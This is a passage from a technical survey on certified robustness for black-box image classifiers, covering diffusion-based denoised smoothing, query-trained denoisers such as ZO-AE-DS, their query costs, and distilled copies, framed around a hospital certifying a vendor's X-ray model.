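4. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
5. Classify the estimate with the unchanged target model and record the label.

The defender repeats these steps for each copy and computes the radius from the votes as usual. Suppose σ is 0.5 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 1. Diffusion models use a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise's standard deviation to 1. The matching αₜ is then 0.5, so the defender multiplies the noisy image by 0.71.

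Running the denoiser only once saves computation and also helps the classifier. The usual step-by-step process adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that were not in the original, so the result looks more realistic but may show a different object. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is mostly faithful to the original.

Denoising step by step without adding fresh noise avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. It runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so the defender needs more computing time but no additional queries.

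Training on many noise levels also makes a better denoiser. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only on noise at σ = 0.5, as Salman and colleagues had done with their denoisers. An unchanged classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures after this model denoised them at that level, compared with 72.3% when the diffusion model was trained on the full range of noise levels.

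On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Their target model was BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

| ℓ2 radius | ResNet-50 with surrogate-trained denoiser | BEiT with diffusion denoiser | Best earlier method that trains its own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
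| 1.5 | 4% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | not reported | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 13.1% | 23.4% |

At radius 0.5, the smoothed BEiT classified 82.8% of clean images correctly. At radius 3.0, the method was 10 points behind the best specially trained classifier. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under very heavy noise the diffusion model generates features of a wrong class.

Part of the gain over Salman and colleagues comes from the classifier, since BEiT is far more accurate than a ResNet-50 and was trained on more data. CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of an unchanged ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues used. Certified accuracy on 500 images was 61.4% at radius 0.25 and 45.2% at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues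 reached 45% and 20% with surrogate-trained denoisers, and 56% and 41% with denoisers trained using the target's gradients.

With 500 images, the margin of error is about four points, so the lead over the white-box denoisers could be partly chance. The lead over the surrogate-trained denoisers is much too large to be explained by chance. On this test, a better denoiser fully made up for the missing gradients.

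The hospital would need more computing power for this improvement because it would have to run the ImageNet diffusion model for every noisy copy. That model has 552 million parameters, compared with BEiT's 305 million. The number of queries to the company would stay the same.

### Improvements that leave the classifier unchanged

Some later attempts to improve diffusion denoising still work with query-only access. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the classifier and the diffusion model unchanged. Its method starts from pure noise and denoises in 20 steps. During the early steps, it blends a little of the real image into the model's current estimate, and the noise added at each step hides part of what was blended in.

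The method certifies the result by limiting how much the steps reveal about the image in total. Several noisy views with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as one view with standard deviation σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four views at σ = 2, for example, reveal as much as one view at σ = 1. The method stops using the real image once it reaches the budget for the chosen σ, so the usual radius formula applies.

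The method helps only under heavy noise. Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared the shares of 250 ImageNet images that smoothing labelled correctly without abstaining. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising scored 62.0% and the best version of the new method scored 61.2%. The new method scored higher at σ = 1.5, with 46.8% against 38.4%, and at σ = 2.0, with 32.0% against 26.8%. The version with the best scores at those two levels classifies five denoised images for each noisy copy, so the hospital would need five times as many queries. A version that classifies only one did nearly as well, scoring 44.8% and 31.2%. These figures do not measure how many images the method can certify at radii above zero.

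The same test included DensePure, a 2023 method that denoises each noisy copy several times, using many steps each time, and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. Shpilevskiy and colleagues say its robustness results are better than those of one-step denoising. In their own test, DensePure with five votes per copy scored 45.6% at σ = 1.5 and 31.2% at σ = 2.0, well ahead of one-step denoising. At σ = 1.0 it scored 61.6%, but one-step denoising did as well with a fifth of the queries.

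No single noise level σ suits every radius, since more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore trains a second network, the variance estimator, to choose σ for each image.

If an attacker could change the chosen noise level, the certificate would fail. Sun and colleagues therefore smooth the variance estimator too and certify that its choice stays constant within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the label. The estimator would run on the hospital's computers, so certifying an X-ray would take no additional queries to the company.

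Training the estimator does take queries, because the defender has to learn which noise level gives each training image the largest radius. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image at each of three noise levels. That takes 15 million queries for all 50,000 training images, which would cost $15,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. They got nearly the same result with a fifth of the images, which would cost about $3,000.

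With an unchanged ImageNet classifier, the system is a compromise between fixed noise levels:

| Noise level | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed at σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

At every radius in the table, at least one fixed noise level does better than the adaptive system. A hospital that knows which radius it needs would therefore do best with a fixed σ chosen for that radius. The adaptive system is more useful to a defender who wants some protection at both small and large radii. Sun and colleagues' more favourable results come from versions that also fine-tune the classifier.

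### Successors that need more than queries

Fine-tuning the classifier can raise certified accuracy considerably. Even the best denoiser leaves an error, because it never predicts the noise perfectly. Hedayatnia and colleagues write the output of one-step denoising as

denoised image = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

where ε is the noise that was really added, on a standard scale, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The leftover error is multiplied by σ, so it tends to grow with the noise. It moves the picture away from the kind of image the classifier learned from.

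Carlini and colleagues had already reduced this problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, fine-tuning raised one classifier's certified accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues went further and fine-tuned on the worst cases. They start with random noise, use the gradient to change it so that the denoised picture confuses the classifier more, and then train the classifier on that picture. On 100 ImageNet images, with a smaller version of BEiT, they measured these certified accuracies:

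| ℓ2 radius | Unchanged classifier | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Fine-tuned on worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Only the company could do this fine-tuning, since it requires gradients and permission to change the parameters. By these figures, a defender who cannot change the classifier loses 10 to 16 points of certified accuracy, though the exact gaps are uncertain because they come from only 100 images.

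*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also does not fit the hospital's situation, because it leaves no target model to protect. It trains one new model to do the work of both denoiser and classifier, using a fraction of the compute needed to run a diffusion model.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation that approximates the model near each input by a linear function. The slopes of that function are the model's gradients, which the company keeps private.

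In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) build a classifier on top of a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They describe each class as an ellipsoid in the space of those numbers and compute a radius in that space from an image's distances to the ellipsoids. To convert this into a radius for the image itself, they need a limit on how fast the encoder's output can change as the image changes. They report state-of-the-art or competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the method produces a new classifier and does not protect the company's classifier.

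### Specialised fields such as medicine

Zhang and colleagues object that a defender may be unable to find a suitable surrogate, especially in medicine. In their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments, Salman and colleagues used surrogates trained on the same dataset and classes as the target. The hospital does not know which X-rays the company used for training or what kind of network it runs.

The test on commercial services weakens this objection a little. Salman and colleagues did not know how those services worked either, and their surrogate-trained denoisers still helped. But the services recognize everyday objects, for which many public classifiers exist, while there may be none for a rare disease.

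The hospital has the diagnoses for its own X-rays, so it could train a surrogate on them. If the surrogate were as accurate as the company's model, the hospital could use it instead and certify it with white-box access. Training a surrogate to protect the company's model therefore makes sense only if the surrogate is good enough to help train a denoiser but not good enough to diagnose patients.

A defender who uses a diffusion denoiser does not need to know the target model's design or even its list of classes, so the part of the objection about the target model does not apply. The same is true of any denoiser trained only on reconstruction, including the simpler one that Salman and colleagues tried.

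The objection still applies to the images. Carlini and colleagues could use published diffusion models because these existed for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that a denoiser usually has to be trained for the kind of image the target receives, or it severely limits the smoothed classifier. A diffusion model trained on photographs of animals and furniture might turn the noise in an X-ray into fur or wood grain.

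Choi and colleagues propose a more general denoiser taken from a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. They use the part of the model that enlarges small pictures, because it tends to preserve existing content instead of inventing more. In the basic version, they leave the description empty, so the defender needs neither images from the target's field nor access to the target's parameters.

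The denoiser must work directly on pixel values. Many popular generators, such as Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture, so they are unsuitable for removing noise from the picture itself. A general model can restore an X-ray well only if it learned enough during training about what X-rays look like. Choi and colleagues also have a stronger version that adapts both the denoiser and the classifier to the task, but only the owner can fine-tune the classifier.

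A hospital may find it easier to train its own denoiser than to find a surrogate, because it has a large archive of X-rays and a diffusion model can learn from them without diagnoses. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, have already used diffusion denoisers with randomized smoothing to certify models that outline structures in medical images. They describe this as the first attempt to certify such models, and found that diffusion models helped overcome the limits of plain smoothing.

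One-step denoising loses small details, which matters more in medical images than in everyday photographs. A dog is still recognizable without the texture of its fur, but a small pneumothorax may appear only as a thin line near the edge of the lung. A denoiser trained mostly on healthy lungs may remove that line along with the noise. The company's model would then classify nearly every copy as healthy, and the hospital would compute a valid certificate with a large radius for a wrong diagnosis.

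Overall certified accuracy could stay high despite this failure, because few of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. The hospital would therefore have to test the wrapper on past X-rays with known diagnoses and calculate certified accuracy separately for patients who had a collapsed lung.

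## Training the denoiser through queries

A defender who has no suitable surrogate can train the denoiser on the target model itself, using queries to estimate the gradients that the owner withholds. This method, called zeroth-order optimization, estimates gradients from differences between output values. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for black-box defense in 2022. On small images, their denoiser comes within a few percentage points of one trained with true gradients, but training it takes billions of queries.

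### Two ways to estimate a gradient

When the hospital trains its denoiser for stability, it can compute everything it needs except how the company's scores respond to each value in the denoised image z. It can still compute the stability loss ℓ(z), which depends only on the scores the company returns. The hospital can therefore change z slightly, query again, and estimate the slope of the loss from the difference.

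The coordinate-wise estimator changes one value at a time:

slopeᵢ ≈ (ℓ(z + μ·eᵢ) − ℓ(z)) / μ

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, and μ is a small step, 0.005 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An image with d values takes d + 1 queries, one for z and one for each changed copy. The estimate is almost exact as long as the loss is nearly linear over that step.

The random-direction estimator changes all the values at once, along q random directions uᵢ of length 1:

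gradient ≈ (1/q) · Σᵢ (d/μ) · (ℓ(z + μ·uᵢ) − ℓ(z)) · uᵢ

Suppose an image had only two values and the true gradient were (1, 0). The slope along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so one query gives the estimate 2 · 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96). The second value is badly wrong, but the direction (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.72, −0.96), so the errors in the second value cancel when the two estimates are averaged. The average estimate over all directions is exactly (1, 0).

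The defender can choose q freely, but a small q leaves large errors in the estimate. The variance is of order d/q, and for a very small step, the average squared error is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient.

The hospital needs the company only for this estimate ĝ. The hospital can then hold ĝ fixed and use its own computers to compute the gradient of the product ĝ · D(x + δ) with respect to the denoiser's parameters. The number of queries therefore depends on how many values z has, and a denoiser with more parameters requires no more queries.

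### Why 3,072 values are too many

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the coordinate-wise estimator would need 3,073 queries per image per training step. Zhang and colleagues considered this impractical and tried random directions instead. They call this direct method ZO-DS, for zeroth-order denoised smoothing. The target model was a ResNet-110.

| Gradient used to train the denoiser | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
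|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 71.80% | 30.22% |
| Estimate from 192 random directions | 44.81% | 5.06% |
| Estimate from 100 random directions | 41.38% | 4.78% |
| Estimate from 20 random directions | 19.50% | 0.60% |

With 192 directions, (d − 1)/q is 16, so the error in the estimate is typically four times as long as the gradient. Training can still make progress because the errors partly cancel over many steps, but the steps have to be small. Zhang and colleagues cut the initial learning rate to a tenth of its usual value to keep training stable. Nearly doubling the number of directions, from 100 to 192, added only 0.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so using more queries improves accuracy slowly.

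### Searching among 192 numbers instead

Zhang and colleagues' solution, ZO-AE-DS, reduces d. It adds an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it. For CIFAR-10, the encoder turns the 3,072 colour values into 192 numbers, and the decoder turns these back into a picture. The autoencoder sits between the denoiser and the target model:

noisy image → denoiser → encoder → 192 numbers → decoder → target model

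The defender knows the decoder's parameters but treats the decoder as part of the black box. The black box then maps 192 numbers to the scores, so its gradient has only 192 components. To use the decoder's own gradients, the defender would first need the target's gradient for all 3,072 colour values, which is the original problem.

Training has two stages. In the first, the defender trains the autoencoder to reconstruct clean pictures, which takes no queries. In the second, the defender freezes the decoder and trains the denoiser and encoder together on a combination of reconstruction loss and stability loss. For one picture, a training step goes like this:

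1. Add noise to the picture, denoise it and encode it as 192 numbers.
2. Decode the numbers, send the resulting picture to the target model and compute the loss from the returned scores. The label to compare them with comes from one query with the clean picture, which the defender can store and reuse.
3. Raise the first of the 192 numbers by 0.005, decode, query and compute the loss again. Do the same for each of the other 191.
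4. Divide the differences by 0.005 to get the 192 slopes.
5. Use the slopes to update the encoder and the denoiser.

Freezing the decoder seems to lower certified accuracy only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the decoder in a test with true gradients, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 38.50% to 38.88%.

These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, where radius 0 means ordinary accuracy:

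| ℓ2 radius | ZO-DS, 192 random directions | ZO-AE-DS, 192 random directions | ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates | Denoiser and autoencoder, true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81% | 63.13% | 72.23% | 75.97% |
| 0.25 | 19.16% | 45.69% | 54.87% | 59.12% |
| 0.5 | 5.06% | 27.84% | 35.50% | 38.50% |
| 0.75 | 0.30% | 10.89% | 16.37% | 18.18% |

Most of the improvement comes from searching a smaller space. With the same number of random directions, the autoencoder raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by almost 23 points, and measuring each coordinate in turn added nearly 8 more. Even with 20 random directions, ZO-AE-DS reached 17.85%, more than three times the direct method's accuracy with 192.

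At radius 0.5, ZO-AE-DS also beat the denoiser that Zhang and colleagues trained with true gradients but without an autoencoder, which had 30.22%. The advantage comes from the autoencoder, which helps with both true and estimated gradients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it acts as an additional smoothing step. When both denoisers were trained with an autoencoder, the one using estimated gradients scored 3 points lower at this radius. With a VGG-16 as the target model, the gap was only 0.2 points.

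### Training from scratch or from a pre-trained denoiser

A denoiser can be trained for reconstruction without any queries and then fine-tuned for stability. Zhang and colleagues found that this pre-training lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 35.50% to 26.26%, and ordinary accuracy from 72.23% to 59.74%. They think a pre-trained denoiser gets stuck in a poor local optimum, a setting of the parameters that no small change improves.

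Training from scratch made 600 passes through the training pictures, while fine-tuning made 200, at a learning rate a hundred times lower. Part of the 9-point gap may therefore come from less training rather than from the different starting point. Fine-tuning also used only a third of the queries, which matters when the model's owner charges for each one.

### Larger images

The autoencoder has to compress larger pictures more strongly, or the number of queries grows with them. Zhang and colleagues tested STL-10, which has photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. At radius 0.5 the certified accuracies were:

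| Dataset | Colour values | Numbers after encoding | Denoiser only, true gradients | Denoiser and autoencoder, true gradients | ZO-AE-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 30.22% | 38.50% | 35.50% |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 21.61% | 34.85% | 26.70% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 68.87% | 53.60% | 43.13% |

On STL-10, training without gradients lowered certified accuracy by 8 points. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 76.6% for the unprotected target model to 45.67% for the wrapped one. Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons. The encoder may have discarded too much, and the small training set may have made errors in the estimated gradients more harmful.

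On the ImageNet subset, the autoencoder lowers certified accuracy by 15 points even when true gradients are available, and the lack of gradients lowers it by another 10. Compressing a photograph 130 to 1 discards detail that the classifier needs, and the loss is permanent because every picture also has to pass through the autoencoder when the system is in use. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, saved in colour, would also be compressed to 1,152 numbers, and the thin line that marks a small pneumothorax might be lost.

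*DeepZero* (2023) avoids this loss by leaving out the autoencoder. Its method trains networks by changing one weight at a time and measuring how the output responds. Doing this for every weight would take too many queries, so each step covers only a small share of the weights. A test before training sets that share for each layer, and the selection keeps changing so that the whole network eventually gets trained.

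On the ten-class ImageNet subset, with the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate as ZO-AE-DS, a denoiser trained by *DeepZero* reached 61.80% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, nearly 19 points more than ZO-AE-DS. It also beat the combined denoiser and autoencoder trained with true gradients. Its ordinary accuracy was 86.02%, against 63.60% for ZO-AE-DS and 89.33% for a denoiser trained with true gradients. For large images, then, the autoencoder's bottleneck reduced accuracy more than the errors in the gradient estimates did.

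DeepZero saves computing time by storing the results of the layers before the changed weight. That would speed up the hospital's share of the work, but each changed weight would still produce a new picture to send to the company.

### A U-Net denoiser and more losses

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, by Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, keeps the optimization method but replaces Zhang and colleagues' denoiser, a plain stack of layers called DnCNN, with a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks the picture in several steps and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from each shrinking step to the matching enlarging step, so the detail does not have to pass through the smallest version. The defender adds the network's output to the noisy picture as a correction.

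They also changed the loss used to train the denoiser. Besides the stability loss, it includes a term that rewards the denoiser when the target's scores for the clean and denoised versions of a picture point in a similar direction. A third term, maximum mean discrepancy, is small when the target's outputs for a batch of denoised pictures are distributed like its outputs for clean ones. They call these outputs "features" in their formula, and a defender with query-only access can compute the term only if the features are scores that the service returns. The total loss has no reconstruction term, so every part of it depends on queries.

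On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the U-Net with an autoencoder had a certified accuracy of 61.32% at radius 0.25, 42.90% at 0.5 and 23.21% at 0.75. Without an autoencoder, using random directions, the U-Net reached 38.31% at radius 0.5, where ZO-DS had failed. With a VGG-16 or a vision transformer as the target, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was within one percentage point of 42.90%.

The added losses seem to matter more than the new denoiser. At radius 0.5, Verma and colleagues measured 33.21% for ZO-AE-DS and 36.01% for the U-Net version with the stability loss alone. The U-Net therefore accounts for about 3 of the 10 points gained, and the two added losses for about 7.

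The gains were bigger on larger images. On STL-10, Verma and colleagues' method reached 47.31% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 26.10% for ZO-AE-DS. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they report leads of about 25 points over Zhang and colleagues' methods.

The paper's headline 35-point margin on CIFAR-10 is less impressive, because it is the margin in ordinary accuracy over ZO-DS, without an autoencoder. The margin in ordinary accuracy over ZO-AE-DS is 9 points.

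The U-Net system with an autoencoder also did not improve with more queries per estimate, which is hard to explain. At radius 0.75, it reached 30.23% with 20 queries, 30.22% with 100 and 23.21% with 192. More queries should give better gradients, so either the results vary a lot between training runs or the tests differed in some other way. If 20 queries are enough, training would need about a ninth as many queries.

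### Baselines and noise levels that do not match

The two papers report different results for the same older methods. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser only, true gradients | 30.22% | 40.89% |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, true gradients | 38.50% | 46.45% |
| ZO-DS | 5.06% | 5.01% |
| ZO-AE-DS | 35.50% | 33.21% |
| U-Net and autoencoder, estimated gradients | not tested | 42.90% |

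How much performance is lost without access to the parameters depends on whose results are used. ZO-AE-DS scores 3 points below its white-box equivalent in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 13 points below it in Verma and colleagues' tests. The U-Net system scores about 6 points below its white-box version, which scored 49.21%.

Salman and colleagues reported 41% for their white-box denoiser at this radius, close to Verma and colleagues' figure, but they chose the best of several noise levels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only one. Carlini and colleagues list an ordinary accuracy of 62% for the system that reached 41% and 72% for the one that did best at radius 0.25, which suggests that the first used more noise. A white-box defender who can choose the noise level would therefore probably do better than ZO-AE-DS at radius 0.5, even without an autoencoder.

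Both papers state the noise variance as σ² = 0.25, which would make σ 0.5, but the results suggest that σ was 0.25. Several of Verma and colleagues' captions give σ = 0.25, and their separate test at σ = 0.5 shows 32.37% at radius 0.5, well below the 42.90% in the main experiment.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have used σ = 0.25, though the evidence is indirect. The classifier they retrained on noisy images for comparison had an ordinary accuracy of 76.44%, and Cohen and colleagues measured 77% for such a classifier at σ = 0.25 and 66% at σ = 0.5. The certified accuracies at radii 0.25 and 0.5 are also within a percentage point of Cohen and colleagues' figures for σ = 0.25. A defender who followed the text literally would train with twice as much noise and get lower accuracy at small radii.

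### The query bill

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ZO-AE-DS trains on 50,000 pictures. Each takes 193 queries per pass, one for the encoded picture and one for each of its 192 numbers, and training makes 600 passes:

50,000 · 193 · 600 = 5.79 billion queries

At $1 per 1,000 queries, the price used in the earlier examples, this would cost $5.8 million. Even with a 90% bulk discount, it would cost $579,000. The full $5.8 million would pay for about 79 years of certifying 200 X-rays a day at the hospital, with 1,000 noisy copies per X-ray.

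Verma and colleagues' coordinate-wise estimator queries the model twice for each number, once with it slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. This makes the slope estimates more accurate but takes about 384 queries per picture, or 11.5 billion in all for the same number of passes.

Larger images cost more per pass. The ten-class ImageNet subset has 38,472 training pictures, and at 1,153 queries each, a single pass takes 44 million queries, or $44,000. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources for the full dataset of about 1.28 million training pictures, which would take nearly 1.5 billion queries per pass.

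Researchers can run these experiments because the "black box" is a model on their own graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues needed about 29 minutes for each pass through CIFAR-10, compared with one minute for a denoiser trained with true gradients. At 29 minutes each, 600 passes take 12 days. The same training through a commercial service that accepted ten pictures a second would take 18 years.

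The owner would probably object long before that. Training one ZO-AE-DS denoiser takes more than 300 times as many queries as the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. The queries also come in groups of 193 nearly identical pictures.

With true gradients, shrinking the encoded image from 192 to 96 numbers lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 1.4 points. If the drop is similarly small with estimated gradients, the defender could use half as many queries.

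More efficient estimators may help further. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one that needed about a sixth as many steps as the standard method to attack a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) reports an average 22-fold speed-up on four mathematical test functions with an estimator that reuses earlier queries. If that speed-up carried over to ZO-AE-DS, training would still take about 260 million queries.

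The results may not carry over to training a denoiser. Both tests optimize one fixed function, so earlier measurements remain useful. Each step of training a denoiser uses a different picture with different noise, and the slopes for one X-ray help little in estimating those for the next. Neither paper includes a test on training a defense.

### Scores, decimals and image files

Training the denoiser through queries requires scores with enough decimal places to show very small changes. Suppose raising one encoded number by 1 would raise the score for "collapsed lung" by 0.1. A step of 0.005 would then change the score by 0.0005, which disappears if the company rounds scores to two or three decimal places.

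Image files can cause a similar problem because they store colours in whole levels, from 0 to 255. A step of length 0.005 in a random direction changes a typical one of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values by about 0.02 levels. A model on the defender's own computer accepts such fractions, but a service that takes ordinary image files would receive the same file every time. The hospital could take larger steps, but the loss is less likely to be linear over them, so the slopes would be less accurate.

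### Comparison with ready-made denoisers

A published diffusion model needs no training queries at all, and on CIFAR-10 it does at least as well. The four systems below all protect an unchanged ResNet-110:

| Denoiser | Training queries | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on surrogates (Salman and colleagues) | none | 45% | 20% |
| ZO-AE-DS (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.8 billion | 54.87% | 35.50% |
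| U-Net and autoencoder (Verma and colleagues) | about 11.5 billion | 61.32% | 42.90% |
| Ready-made diffusion model (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | none | 61.4% | 45.2% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their 2-point lead over the U-Net at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. Their lead of nearly 10 points over ZO-AE-DS is too large for that. Training with queries did improve on training with surrogates, but better denoisers have since achieved the same improvement without queries.

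Additional data does not explain the diffusion model's result. In one test, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model and a classifier both trained only on CIFAR-10, and certified 70.6% of images at radius 0.25 and 55.7% at 0.5. The classifier was a Wide-ResNet, which is stronger than a ResNet-110, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table.

Verma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about diffusion models. They compared six denoisers, and the diffusion model did better than four of the others but worse than their own U-Net. They suggest it did worse than the U-Net because it adds noise several times, which makes zeroth-order optimization unstable. This explanation implies that they trained the diffusion model through queries and ran it for several steps, while Carlini and colleagues leave theirs unchanged and run it once. The result therefore shows that diffusion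 models are a poor choice for query-based training, but it has little bearing on ready-made ones. The instability is also doubtful, because in Verma and colleagues' measurements, gradient estimates varied less for the diffusion model than for any other denoiser except the U-Net.

One weakness of ready-made denoisers is that the pictures they produce differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the denoiser through queries could in principle correct this mismatch by adapting the pictures to the classifier. The model's owner can instead fine-tune the classifier on denoised pictures. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) refines this second approach by leaving out pictures in which the denoiser has introduced misleading content.

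The mismatch also affects other tasks. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), adding heavy noise to unattacked pictures and removing it with a diffusion model lowered classification accuracy from 94.89% to 80.60% and a score for outlining objects from 79.26 to 61.30. Light noise hardly changed either measure.

### When training through queries is worth the cost

The hospital should first try an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, and train one on its own archive if none suits X-rays. It can reuse either kind if it changes supplier. A denoiser trained through queries is adapted to one company's model, and the hospital might have to pay for further training if the company updates that model.

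Query-based training makes more sense when queries are nearly free. For example, the company might install its classifier at the hospital as a sealed device that accepts images and returns scores without revealing the parameters. If the device were as fast as Zhang and colleagues' graphics processor, the hospital could run the training in about two weeks. Query-based training also makes sense for an owner whose own system includes a part without usable gradients, such as an older program that prepares the images.

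ZO-AE-DS may also suit models that output images, such as networks that reconstruct medical images from scanner signals. Randomized smoothing usually takes a vote over labels, which these models don't produce, but a denoiser can still make them less sensitive to perturbations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with attacks of ℓ2 size 2. Under attack, the root mean squared error of the reconstructed images was 0.493 for the undefended network and 0.217 with ZO-AE-DS. Without an attack, the defense raised the error from 0.112 to 0.141. These figures describe one kind of attack and are not certificates.

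A defender who pays for each query could use a small number of them to fine-tune a denoiser that already works. Verma and colleagues found that a pre-trained denoiser performed very well early in fine-tuning and then stopped improving. In their test, it ended up 13 points worse at radius 0.5 than a denoiser trained from scratch, but a hospital with a limited budget would stop early anyway. Ten passes through 10,000 X-rays with 20 random directions each would take 2.1 million queries and cost about $2,100. The gradient estimates would be rough, so the hospital should compare the certified accuracy of both denoisers on held-out X-rays and keep the original if the new one is no better.

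## Certifying a copy of the model

A defender can also use its queries to build a copy of the target model. It has white-box access to the copy, so it can train it on noisy images and certify it without further queries. Li, Wu and colleagues do this with DUCD (distillation-based universal black-box defense) in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, a 2024 preprint whose peer-reviewed version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in September 2025. In the preprint, the copies are nearly as accurate as the originals, but several of the certified accuracies cannot be right.

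### Training the copy

Li and colleagues send images to the target and collect its logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. They then train the copy to produce the same logits. With t for the target's logits and a for the copy's, the loss over C classes is

loss = |t₁ − a₁| + |t₂ − a₂| + … + |t_C − a_C|

If the company's model gives an X-ray a score of 2.0 for "collapsed lung" and −1.0 for "healthy", and the copy gives 1.5 and −0.8, the loss is 0.7. The copy is a ResNet-18 whatever the design of the company's model.

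Training ends when the defender uses up its query budget, which is 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 2 million for each of two easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). At $1 per 1,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 queries would cost $20,000. A service that accepted ten images a second would take 23 days to answer them.

The defender then pays only for its own computing time. Certifying an X-ray through the company's service costs about $1.10 with 1,000 noisy copies, so a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would recover the $20,000 in about three months. It would also no longer have to upload patients' images.

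The budget comes to 400 queries for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A defender who always sent the same unaltered images could store the answers and need only 50,000 queries. But developers usually crop or mirror the images differently in each training pass, and each new version needs a new query.

### Choosing the noise

To certify the copy, Li and colleagues use randomized smoothing, but they also vary the shape of the noise. They draw each random number from a distribution whose density is proportional to

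exp(−|x/α|^β)

Here β sets the shape and α the width. Gaussian noise, the usual choice, has β = 2. Laplace noise, with β = 1, has a sharper peak and produces extreme values more often. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of β on SVHN and scored each by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The best value was 0.75 for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes, and 2.75 for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For ℓ2, the score rose from 1.424 with Gaussian noise to 1.708 with β = 2.75.

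The main results don't use this tuning. To compare with other defenses on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues went back to Laplace noise for ℓ1 and Gaussian noise for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The gain on SVHN may also be unusually large. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022), which introduced the noise search, improved the ℓ2 score on handwritten digits only from 2.198 to 2.208. For ℓ∞, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for large images no noise in this family beats Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.

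### How closely the copy matches the original

Li and colleagues measured these accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

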